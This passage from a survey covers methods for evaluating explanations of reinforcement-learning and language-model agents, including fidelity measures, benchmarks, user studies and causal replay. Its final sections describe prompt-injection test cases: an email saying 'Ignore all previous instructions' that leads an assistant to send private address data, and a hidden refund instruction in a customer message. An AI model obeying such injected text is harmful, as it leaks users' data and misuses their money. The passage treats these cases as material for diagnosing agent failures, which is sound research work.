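Many papers call this number fidelity. It is easy to compute, but it has several weaknesses, which two papers from 2026 illustrate.

A surrogate can agree closely with an agent for trivial reasons. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), the A2C agents for two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, took the same action in every recorded state. A surrogate that always names this action matches the agent perfectly, so its score is uninformative. Evaluators should compare a surrogate's score with that of one that always names the agent's most common action.

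Agreement also weights every state equally, although a wrong action may be harmless in one state and fatal in another. In LunarLander, a decision tree matched a DQN agent in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of its return. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a probability for each action, matched the agent in 73.0 per cent of states but earned 198.4 per cent of its return. An earlier paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), found similar mismatches in Atari games. A logistic regression for a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man reached 82.9 per cent agreement but played badly, while a decision tree for a DQN agent in RoadRunner reached only 54.7 per cent agreement but played better than the agent.

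Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the primary measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense if the goal is to replace the network with a readable policy, but it is a mistake if the goal is to explain the network. A surrogate that earns twice the agent's return clearly behaves differently from the agent, so a person who studied it would learn how to land a spacecraft but not why this agent lands it badly.

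The surrogate that was tested may also not be the one people read. The paper shows its decision trees cut to three levels so that they fit on the page, but the reported agreement and return are for the full trees. A full tree may be too large for anyone to follow, and the paper does not give the agreement of the short version. In the Atari games, the trees also branch on sixteen features computed by the network, using tests such as whether feature 13 is above 0.81, and nobody knows what these features mean. LunarLander is easier to interpret because its features are physical quantities such as speed and angle.

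A surrogate can match all of the agent's decisions and still misrepresent why the agent made them. In the quieter building, the false rule that the robot takes the detour when its battery is low would score 100 per cent. If an experimenter charged the battery on evenings when the door was locked, the rule's agreement on those evenings would drop to zero.

### Collections of measures

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these tests so that people can compare explanation methods for agents under the same conditions. It contains a set of environments, a set of methods that score the features of a state, and five measures. One measure masks the highest-scored features and counts how often the agent's action stays the same, which should rarely happen. Another masks the lowest-scored features, after which the action should nearly always stay the same. Two more add noise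 to the high-scored or low-scored features and measure how much the agent's output changes. The fifth measures stability, which is how much the explanation changes relative to a small change in the input.

The first four are forms of the deletion test, so their results also depend on how one hides or disturbs a feature. Stability is a different property, since a method that gave the same explanation for every state would be perfectly stable but would fail the randomisation check.

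Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, goes beyond attributions and proposes four measures for any kind of explanation:

- *D*, the difference in performance between the agent's model and the logic presented as its explanation
- *R*, the number of rules in the explanation
- *F*, the number of features it uses
- *S*, its stability when the data change slightly

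The last three work as penalties on performance. For rules, the penalty is

λ × (number of rules − c)

if the number of rules exceeds c, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02. The penalty for features has the same form, and Rosenfeld suggests that about seven might be free of charge, after a well-known estimate of how many items people can keep in mind. For stability, one draws slightly different samples of the data, produces an explanation from each, and measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity).

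Rosenfeld wants these measures because a user study can seem to confirm a false explanation if users are satisfied with it. He repeats a dilemma from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin: if an explanation's logic differs from the agent's, it is unclear what a study of it evaluates, and if the logic is the same, the explanation could replace the agent. The second half is less persuasive for an explanation of a single decision, which can be true even if it couldn't replace the whole policy.

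Only D has much to do with faithfulness, and it is a weak test. Two models can perform equally well without being equivalent, although Rosenfeld writes that they are equivalent if the difference in performance is zero. For example, two programs that each miss five cancers in a thousand scans have equal accuracy even if they miss different ones. R and F measure simplicity, which helps the reader, but they don't measure whether the explanation is true. Rosenfeld also claims that the measures can't suffer from confirmation bias, but somebody has to choose λ and c, and he proposes user studies as one way to do it.

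The large number of measures also makes it harder to choose one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of explainable AI in general, drew on 362 publications and grouped the metrics it found into 41 kinds. A developer can easily find one on which a favoured method does well.

Even simple measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that in 100 of the delivery robot's trips, the corridor is clear 50 times, a person is in it 30 times, and the door is closed 20 times, with both obstacles never present together. One explanation says that the robot takes the detour only if a person is in the corridor, and another says that it does so only if the door is closed. Each leaves out half of the robot's rule. The average returns are calculated from the action values given at the start, and the last column shows how often each rule matches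 the robot's choice if an experimenter sets up the four combinations of door and person equally often.

| Explanation | Agreement on ordinary trips | Average return | Agreement on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour only if a person is present | 80% | 6.1 | 75% |
| Detour only if the door is closed | 70% | 6.2 | 75% |
| The robot's actual rule | 100% | 6.5 | 100% |

The rule about people scores higher on agreement because closed doors are rarer than people. The rule about the door scores higher on return because the robot loses 2 points for driving to a closed door and 1 for waiting for a person. When the experimenter controls the situations, the two rules are equally wrong. A heavy penalty for length could rank a false rule above the true one. If each rule after the first subtracts 0.25 from the agreement, and the two obstacles count as two rules, the robot's actual rule scores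 0.75 and the rule about people scores 0.80.

These numbers serve different purposes. A caretaker who wants to predict what the robot will do tomorrow can use agreement on ordinary trips, and a developer who wants to replace its network can use return. Someone who wants to know what the robot responds to needs the last column, the only one that requires an experiment.

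## Testing whether an explanation helps people

Only tests with people show whether a faithful explanation is also useful, and few researchers run them. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

### What the tasks measure

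In a typical study, people see explanations of an agent and then do a task with a known right answer. A good score means different things for different tasks.

The simplest task is to predict the agent's next action. Experimenters can check the answer by running the policy, and a good score shows that people can imitate the policy in situations like the ones tested. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the action may be easy to guess. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who predicts single actions well may not know what the actions are for. The task also can't be used to test explanations that mention the next action, since they would give away the answer.

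In another task, people try to tell a sound agent from one with a known defect, such as being unable to see part of the screen. A buyer might make a similar check before accepting a system. This can be easier than understanding how the agent plays, because people may only need to notice that one object never affects its decisions.

When several agents have learned from different rewards, researchers can ask people to describe each agent's strategy or to choose the best agent for a job. Choosing an agent also requires knowledge of the job. A caretaker might learn that one robot avoids people and another always takes the shortest route, but still not know which delivers more parcels in a day.

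In a repair task, people see a run that ended badly and say which action should have been different. A good score shows that they can predict the consequences of actions. It is weaker evidence that they understand the agent, since a good driver may know how to avoid a crash without knowing anything about how the agent decides.

In *goal identification*, people choose the agent's goal from a list. The experimenters know the answer because they trained each agent with a different reward. A good score shows that people can connect single decisions to what the agent achieves over a whole run, provided the agent learned to pursue its reward. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking about sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but they know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal.

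Counterfactual explanations need extra care to test because they describe a change to the state that would make the agent act differently. If people are then asked for such a change, they only have to repeat what they just read. Experimenters can avoid this by asking about new states.

### Ratings and performance

Many researchers instead ask people how clear, satisfying or helpful they found an explanation, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings measure people's opinion of an explanation but not whether it helps them do anything. They call an explanation's ability to change how people behave *actionability*. Ratings may also vary with the wording of the questions and with who answers them, which makes results hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers also argue that researchers often borrow questionnaires without a grounding in survey design, then claim success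 without testing the explanation on its intended audience or for its intended purpose.

Some researchers recommend collecting participants' ratings as well as measuring their performance, because comparing the two can reveal overconfidence. People who are confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than those who got no explanation. These researchers also recommend that every study include a group without explanations, since people may do well by guessing or because they already know the game.

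The word "objective" has two meanings in this literature. Gyevnar and Towers use it for measures of what people do. *XRL-Bench* (2024) uses it for measures that involve no people, such as masking features and rerunning the agent. It argues that people favour simple explanations, so relying too much on human evaluation may reward persuasiveness. This is a good argument against asking people to rate explanations, but a weaker one against giving them tasks, because a persuasive false explanation will lead them to wrong answers if the experimenters pick situations where it makes wrong predictions.

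### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

Towers and colleagues used goal identification to compare four kinds of explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts, but can briefly eat the ghosts after eating an energy pill. One agent earned a point for each dot, and another earned a point for each energy pill and each ghost. A third earned half a point for every time step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every time step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. The researchers included this last goal to test whether people can recognise behaviour that looks irrational.

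The 100 participants, none of whom had to be experts, took part online. Each answered four questions about each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. The explanations were:

- a video of the agent's play from a similar situation in its training
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen that most affect the chosen action

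Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The two middle columns of the table combine the answers that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers given confidently | Correct among confident answers | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
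| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

If the 400 answers were independent, guessing would usually produce a score between 21 and 29 per cent. The next-action sentences and the saliency maps therefore did no better than guessing.

The predicted rewards did better mainly because of one goal. Participants recognised the agent in 50.5 per cent of cases when its goal was to die. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. To distinguish the other three, participants had to work out how large and how frequent the rewards were, and they averaged only about 30 per cent on those goals.

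Participants also identified one goal, survival, correctly 46.5 per cent of the time from the next-action sentences, but this may partly reflect how often they chose that answer. They chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, so they would have been right about 36 per cent of the time for that goal even if the sentences had been uninformative. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that an agent was trying to survive.

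When people saw the saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, they most often thought the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues explain that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the features that matter in the network's decisions are the ones people expect to matter for that goal.

Even with the videos, participants recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3 per cent of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5 per cent of the time. They often mistook the dot-eating agent for the hunter. The two are easy to confuse because any agent eats dots as it moves through the maze.

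People's confidence predicted their accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentences, only 21 per cent of the 48 "very confident" answers were right. People's ratings of their own understanding were no better at predicting accuracy. They rated the next-action sentences almost as high as the videos, and gave the predicted rewards the lowest ratings although these produced the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people rated their understanding of an explanation and how well they did with it. However, a score based on four questions is so noisy that it would hide all but a strong correlation. The comparison between methods is more reliable because it uses 400 answers for each method.

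The task may favour explanations that show future behaviour. A goal concerns what an agent does over many steps, and a video of those steps nearly shows the answer. A SARFA map or a next-action sentence describes a single decision, and agents with different goals often make the same move. For example, an agent rewarded for eating dots and an agent rewarded for surviving may both turn left to escape a ghost. The low scores for SARFA maps and next-action sentences therefore don't show that they fail to explain single decisions.

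The objection doesn't justify the way people use saliency maps, though. In most of the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected from research papers, researchers drew conclusions about an agent's strategy from such maps, and the participants in this study were usually wrong when they tried something similar. The predicted rewards also concerned the future but helped little with three of the four goals, so information about the future is not enough to make an explanation succeed at this task.

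It is less clear why the videos worked, because people might have learned as much from any clip of the agent playing, and the study had no group that watched one. The next-action sentence is a kind of baseline, since Gyevnar and Towers propose it as one form of the "no explanation" condition. Towers and colleagues mention other weaknesses. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, there were no attention checks after the start, and the agents sometimes played badly even when judged by their own goals.

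### Counterfactuals in four studies

Olson and colleagues asked 60 non-experts in machine learning to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship. The participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction. They then studied 20 frames from the two agents' games, each with a counterfactual frame and a picture highlighting the differences, and noted which objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own notes and answered the question about the malfunction again.

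Of the 30 participants who saw frames from Olson's generative method, 17 (57 per cent) picked the flawed agent after the videos and 27 (90 per cent) after the explanations. None could name the specific flaw after the videos, but 60 per cent could after the explanations. The other 30 participants saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently. The number who picked the flawed agent fell from 19 (63 per cent) to 14 (47 per cent), a drop small enough to be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison can't normally separate the effect of an explanation from that of extra time and practice, but the second group had the same time and practice and did not improve.

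The success is surprising because many of these counterfactuals were probably false. In tests by Huber and colleagues, the same flawed agent chose the intended action in only 17 per cent of Olson's frames. They suggest that the method is still good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged. The ship stayed in place in all of Olson's counterfactuals for the flawed agent, so participants could find the defect by noticing this. The highlights also helped, since participants most often said that they had relied mainly on them.

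Huber and colleagues set a harder task in their own study of GANterfactual-RL. They recruited 90 people and analysed the answers of 81. Everyone watched three Pacman agents, seeing five important moments from each agent's play and the action it took. A control group saw nothing else, while the other two groups also saw a counterfactual frame for each moment, either from Olson's method or from GANterfactual-RL. Participants then picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and scored a point for each agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones. The control group averaged 0.8 out of 3, the group with Olson's frames 1.18, and the group with GANterfactual-RL frames 1.65.

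The difference between 0.8 and 1.65 is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the exclusions may have exaggerated it. The researchers kept all 30 members of the control group in the analysis but excluded 7 of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could not apply to the control group. They may therefore have removed more inattentive people from the groups with explanations.

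The same participants also chose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual improved these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that the choice requires knowledge of Pacman as well as of the agents. An aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts even if it dies sooner, but people often assume that the agent that lives longer will score more.

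Participants were not more satisfied with the explanations that helped them. In the task about strategies, average satisfaction was 3.77 out of 5 in the control group and 3.20 with Olson's frames. For GANterfactual-RL, a one-sided test for higher satisfaction than in the control group gave a p-value of 0.996, which suggests that satisfaction was lower. Some participants complained about visual errors in the frames, and interpreting an extra picture for every moment also takes more work.

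In the user study of RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. The participants studied two agents in the small grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon. For each agent, they saw ten states with counterfactuals from either RACCER or GANterfactual-RL, then predicted the agent's action in ten other states without any explanation. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.19 per cent of the time, compared with 70.94 per cent for GANterfactual-RL. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about half a question in ten. Because there was no group without explanations, the study doesn't show how much either method helped. People could have learned a good deal just from seeing which action the agent took in the first ten states.

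One agent preferred cheap routes and the other preferred fast ones. Participants also had to say which agent they would use to save money or time. They were right 53.17 per cent of the time with RACCER and 58.62 per cent with GANterfactual-RL, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant.

In their study of ACTER, Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 people ten car crashes on a simulated motorway. They told one group which earlier action to change and what the agent should have done instead. They told the other group only which action to change. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations and had to find the action to change and a way to prevent each crash. Nine of the new crashes counted towards the results.

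| | Full counterfactual | Action to change only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Prevented the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The full counterfactuals made no significant difference to performance, but people who saw them rated them as more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent. In Huber's study, by contrast, people performed better but were less satisfied. Ratings alone would have led to the wrong conclusion in both studies.

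### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies used different comparisons. Huber and colleagues compared counterfactuals with no explanation, while the ACTER study compared a full explanation with part of the same explanation. The ACTER study found no measurable benefit from naming the better action in addition to the action that should change. Both groups may still have done better than people given no explanation would have.

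The tasks also require different kinds of reasoning. Olson's and Huber's participants had to name an object, and a counterfactual frame shows directly which objects change. To prevent a new crash, a person has to predict how several cars will move over several steps, and an explanation of a different crash helps only indirectly with that. Gajcin and Dusparic likewise suspect that these chains of events were too long for non-experts. They leave open whether people who know reinforcement learning would do better.

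A third difference is that participants in Huber's study answered questions about the cases they had seen explained, whereas those in the ACTER study had to apply what they had learned to new crashes. This can't fully explain the different results, because participants in the RACCER study also faced new states, and the quality of the counterfactuals still made a small difference. But the RACCER participants only had to predict one action on a five-by-five grid, which is much simpler than a motorway.

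Participants failed to choose correctly between agents in both studies that tested this. They may have lacked the expertise to do so in Pacman, but that explanation is less plausible in the grid game, where they only had to say which agent was cheaper and which was faster. The agents in that game differed most clearly in whether they went round a wall or chopped it down, and perhaps too few of the explained states involved that decision.

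Huber's study gives the best evidence about the effect of the task, because the same participants used the same explanations for both tasks. Participants got better at saying what an agent responded to but not at judging which agent would perform better. Counterfactual states may be more helpful for finding out what influences an agent than for predicting the results of its actions. The other studies fit this interpretation but differ in too many ways to confirm it.

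### Saliency maps and hand-written explanations

An earlier study by Huber and others tested saliency maps on a similar task about the strategies of Pacman agents. It combined the maps with a *policy summary*, a selection of important moments from an agent's play. Huber and colleagues reported that adding the maps did not help people more than the summary alone. Participants reached 37 per cent of the maximum score, compared with about half in the later study of GANterfactual-RL. The maps also did not help people choose between agents or make them more satisfied.

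Huber and colleagues also cite a study by Septon and others of *reward decomposition*, which shows how much each source of reward contributes to an action's value. Participants in that study scored 60 per cent. But the method works only for agents designed for it, while the other methods can explain existing agents. The scores are only roughly comparable across studies because the agents and participants differed.

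These results seem to conflict with the chess study by Puri and colleagues, in which skilled players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without them. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A chess player who learns which pieces matter to a strong program can use her own knowledge to find the move, without having to work out what the program is trying to achieve. Participants in the Ms. Pacman study had to infer the agent's goals, and most had no expert knowledge to help them interpret a highlighted region.

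Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared a wider range of explanations in a study of 286 people. Participants read short paragraphs and answered multiple-choice questions with a virtual assistant that suggested an answer. Seven groups also saw an explanation, and an eighth did not. The explanations were counterfactuals, feature scores, a sentence naming the most relevant feature, similar past cases, a small decision tree, probabilities for each answer, and the percentage of experts who had chosen each answer.

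People rated the counterfactuals, the sentences about features and the similar cases as more explainable than the probabilities. Explainability ratings rose with trust in the assistant and with the number of correct answers. Explanations did not make people more or less likely to follow the assistant's suggestions.

The link between ratings and performance, which seems to contradict the Ms. Pacman result, may have arisen because participants knew how well they had done when they filled in the final questionnaire. They had seen the right answer and their running score after every question, and people who have done well may think better of the assistant and its explanations. Silva and colleagues say they did not investigate what caused the link.

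The study provides little evidence about explanations of trained agents, because the researchers prepared the explanations themselves, to make sure they were good, instead of computing them from a model. This is a sensible way to compare formats, such as a sentence and a chart, but it can't show whether people would prefer the counterfactuals that existing methods produce, which may contain visual errors or change a dozen features at once.

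### The value of a better decision

All these scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well people could have done. If people prevent only 18.5 per cent of crashes after an explanation, the explanation may contain too little information, or they may be failing to use it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to separate these possibilities. It treats an explanation as information for a specific decision and measures its value by how much the decision improves.

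To apply their method, one specifies the possible actions, the facts the decision-maker is uncertain about, and a score for each combination of action and fact. One then compares real people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how all the available information relates to the facts and always takes the action with the highest expected score. There are three values to calculate:

- *Theoretical value* = ideal score with all the information − ideal score with none
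- *Human-complementary value* = ideal score with all the information − ideal score using only the choices people made without the explanation
- *Behavioural value* = people's actual score with the explanation − their actual score without it

Suppose a reviewer has to choose between a sound agent and a flawed one. Without an explanation, she is right 50 per cent of the time. With the explanation she is right 60 per cent of the time, though ideal use of it would make her right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation's theoretical value is therefore 30 percentage points and its behavioural value is 10, a third of the possible gain. A shorter explanation or training in reading it might help her gain more of the other 20 points. If ideal use would make her right only 62 per cent of the time, she would already be using nearly all the information at 60 per cent, and only a more informative explanation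 would help.

The human-complementary value matters when people already know something. If another reviewer chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time without an explanation, and is equally reliable for both agents, an explanation can add only 10 of the 30 points. Researchers can estimate this before testing any explanation on people by collecting decisions from a small group who work without one.

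Guo and colleagues prove that if an ideal decision-maker already has the input and the model's output, she gains nothing from an explanation computed solely from them. Such an explanation can only help people use information they already have. This result applies to a doctor who has a patient's scan and the model's prediction, but not to a reviewer who must decide which of two agents is flawed. The reviewer can't tell from one frame and one action, but she can with a counterfactual frame made by probing the agent. So when the question is about the agent itself, the ideal decision-maker's score has to be calculated with the explanation as part of her information.

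The same distinction helps to interpret the Ms. Pacman study. If the predicted rewards were accurate, an ideal reader who knew the four reward schemes could probably have recognised the surviving agent by its steady half-points and the dying agent by its losses, and told the other two apart by how often they scored. She would then have done far better than 34.9 per cent. People probably struggled mainly because they could not use the information in the predicted rewards. A sentence like "the agent moves left", by contrast, contains little information to use. This is only an estimate from the rewards, because Towers and colleagues did not calculate ideal scores.

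Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier studies in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words also raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the benefit of the real highlights may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. Researchers can't detect this by comparing only with a group that sees no explanations, so studies of saliency maps for agents would also benefit from a group that sees random maps.

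In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. No explanation changed their accuracy by more than 2 points. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's unaided decisions already reflected, so Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the failure. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

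The method only works for cases with a known right answer, and somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Approving a flawed agent may be far worse than rejecting a sound one, so two explanations that lead to equal accuracy can differ greatly in value. With images or text, few cases are exactly alike, so the researchers have to group similar ones before they can estimate the ideal score, and the estimate depends on how they group them.

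A high behavioural value also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. In the quieter building, the false rule about the low battery helps a caretaker plan deliveries as much as the true rule about the locked door does, but only until somebody charges the battery.

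## Explaining the actions of language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far observed one frame or a short list of readings and picked one of a few actions. A language-model agent reads a long text and writes the next part. The text is the history of the agent's run: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, notes saved from earlier conversations, the agent's earlier steps, and its tools' results. The agent's action is also text, such as a call to a refund tool that gives an order number and an amount.

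Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, give the example of a shop's support agent. A customer asks about a delayed parcel, and the agent immediately issues a refund that the customer didn't request. The cause is a note in the agent's memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores from customers.

An attribution for this agent scores whole messages, tool results and earlier steps, or the sentences in them, because single words mean little out of context. It usually explains the logarithm of the action's probability. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

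The history contains the agent's own earlier decisions, which makes attribution scores harder to interpret. If the support agent wrote "I will refund this order" one step before the refund call, that sentence makes the call nearly certain and gets a high score, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose a refund. Deleting part of a history can also produce one that never occurs in practice, such as a history with a tool call but no result. Many agents run on models available only as a hosted service, so outsiders can't compute gradients.

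### Attribution compared with a judge's checklist

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, concluded that attribution works for classifiers but can't reliably diagnose the failures of agents. Their classifiers decided whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. The researchers ranked the words by importance, changed the text slightly, and ranked them again. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. These numbers measure how stable the rankings are, not whether they are accurate.

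The agents attempted the 50 tasks of TAU-bench Airline, which involve searching for, changing and cancelling bookings, and 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. They ran on o4-mini and GPT-4.1, both from 2025. GPT-5 checked the log of each run for breaches of six rules, without being given the outcome. In TAU-bench, it flagged failures to track the state of the task in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Runs with such a failure succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for the others.

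Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success from the judge's six verdicts, then used SHAP to attribute its predictions to those verdicts. The rules about following the user's intent, tracking the state and using tools correctly received the highest scores. The researchers conclude that attribution can summarise which lapses are associated with failure across many runs, but can't show where a particular run went wrong.

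The design doesn't support a conclusion about agents. The regression's inputs were six verdicts about a whole run, so no method could have used them to locate a particular step in it. Nobody applied SHAP to the agent's history or to its choice of action. The correlation of 0.86 and the failure to locate errors come from different models and measures, so they don't show that the same method works in one setting and fails in the other.

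The evidence for the judge's checklist is also limited. It usefully describes individual runs, but nobody compared its verdicts with known causes of failure. The state-tracking percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. By an exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 for a single rule, and the chance of finding at least one such gap among six rules is higher. In AssistantBench, only two runs succeeded, too few to compare with the failures.

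### From components of the history to sentences

Qian and colleagues apply attribution to the agent's action. Their method first finds the important components of the history, such as a message or a tool result, then scores the sentences inside them.

For the first stage, they reveal the history one component at a time, in the order in which it happened, and calculate how likely the model would be to take the final action a at each point. The score of component i is the gain it brings:

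gᵢ = log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

The following probabilities for the support agent are invented.

| Component revealed | Probability of the refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | 0.001 | – |
| Customer's question | 0.004 | 1.4 |
| Note about earlier refunds | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Agent's thought that a refund would please the customer | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The note gets the highest score. This calculation resembles a Shapley value, but it reveals the features in one order instead of averaging over all possible orders. Using the actual order avoids impossible histories, since each partial history occurred. But if the memory held two notes and either was enough to produce the refund, the first would get nearly all the credit.

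The second stage calculates two numbers for each sentence s in a high-scoring component, where H is the history up to the end of that component:

Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H)

Drop measures how necessary the sentence is, and Hold measures how close it comes to being sufficient by itself. The sentence's score is the sum of the two. The term log p(a | H) cancels in this sum, so the score compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. As with the delivery robot's Shapley values, you can't tell from this single number whether a sentence was necessary, sufficient or moderately both.

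Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they constructed with Llama-3.1-70B. In one, an assistant reads an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions" and sends private address data to a stranger. The method picked out the email from the run's components and the injected instruction from the email's sentences. In another, an assistant set up to encourage frugality recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring sentence was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

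To measure accuracy, the researchers had five people mark the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and counted only sentences that all five marked. The method's top sentence was among these 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for removing one sentence at a time. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, a difference of about two cases. The reference answers are people's opinions about what should have influenced the agent, so a method that correctly found an influence nobody expected would be marked wrong, even though explanations are most valuable in such cases. The researchers did not score the first stage.

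### Rerunning an agent from one step

If one can run the agent again, one can test which step was important instead of relying on opinion. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model and intervenes on one step at a time. The program can resample the step from the same model, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap in another model. The agent then continues. Because a language model's output is partly random, the program repeats this many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

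The basic test is to resample one of the agent's steps. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent decides on a refund in 40 per cent of cases and always carries out its decision.

| Step drawn again | Reruns that end in a refund |
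|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide to refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order seems as important as the decision to refund, although it made no difference, because resampling an early step also resamples every later decision, including the one that mattered. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would. Here, that is the decision to refund, since the step that issued the refund only carried it out.

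This rule finds decisions that could have turned out differently. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction every time, all four rows would show 100 per cent and the test would find no cause. Only replacing the customer's message would show that it was responsible.

Testing one step at a time also fails when two steps cause a failure only together. Shah built an artificial model of this case. Judging by the figures, each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the first step's effect is 0.91 too. Redrawing only the second has an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

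Shapley values divide the total correctly. The program keeps a group of steps as they were in the actual run and resamples the rest, and v is the resulting failure rate. The exact Shapley value for each of the two steps is 0.455. Shah's program, which samples random orders of the steps instead of trying all of them, estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for a third step that had no influence. In another artificial model with three steps, the point-of-commitment rule identified the step that mattered.

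These tests show that the program calculates what it is meant to, but not how well it diagnoses real agents, because Shah tested its accuracy only on artificial models with known causes.

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input, even at the setting meant to prevent this, because the order of the arithmetic depends on what else the server is processing. The program therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. In Shah's experience, replays were exact when a model ran alone on a local computer with a fixed random seed.

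Like the delivery robot's fresh runs without the trolley, the reruns also draw new random events. They therefore show how often the agent goes wrong from a given point, but not what would have happened in that particular run. Shah leaves matching the random events for later work, since they are hard to match once two histories have diverged.

The number of model calls rises quickly with the length of the run. Rerunning a 20-step run from each step to the end, 50 times per step, takes 10,500 calls if every step needs one call. With 50 reruns, an estimated failure rate near 50 per cent still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Computing Shapley values also requires reruns for many groups of steps.

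Some actions can't be repeated or undone for an experiment. An agent can't send the same payment 50 times, or unsend an email. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools that have no real effects. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add that external services change and some of the state may be hidden, so the text of a run isn't enough to restore the situation. An engineer needs snapshots of the whole environment, saved during the original run.

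### Finding the faulty step from the log

Because of these obstacles, many researchers try to identify the faulty step from the log alone. Their usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 logs of failed runs in which several language-model agents worked together. Automatically designed teams of agents produced 126 of the logs, and a team designed by hand produced 58. Experts agreed on the faulty step in each log, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

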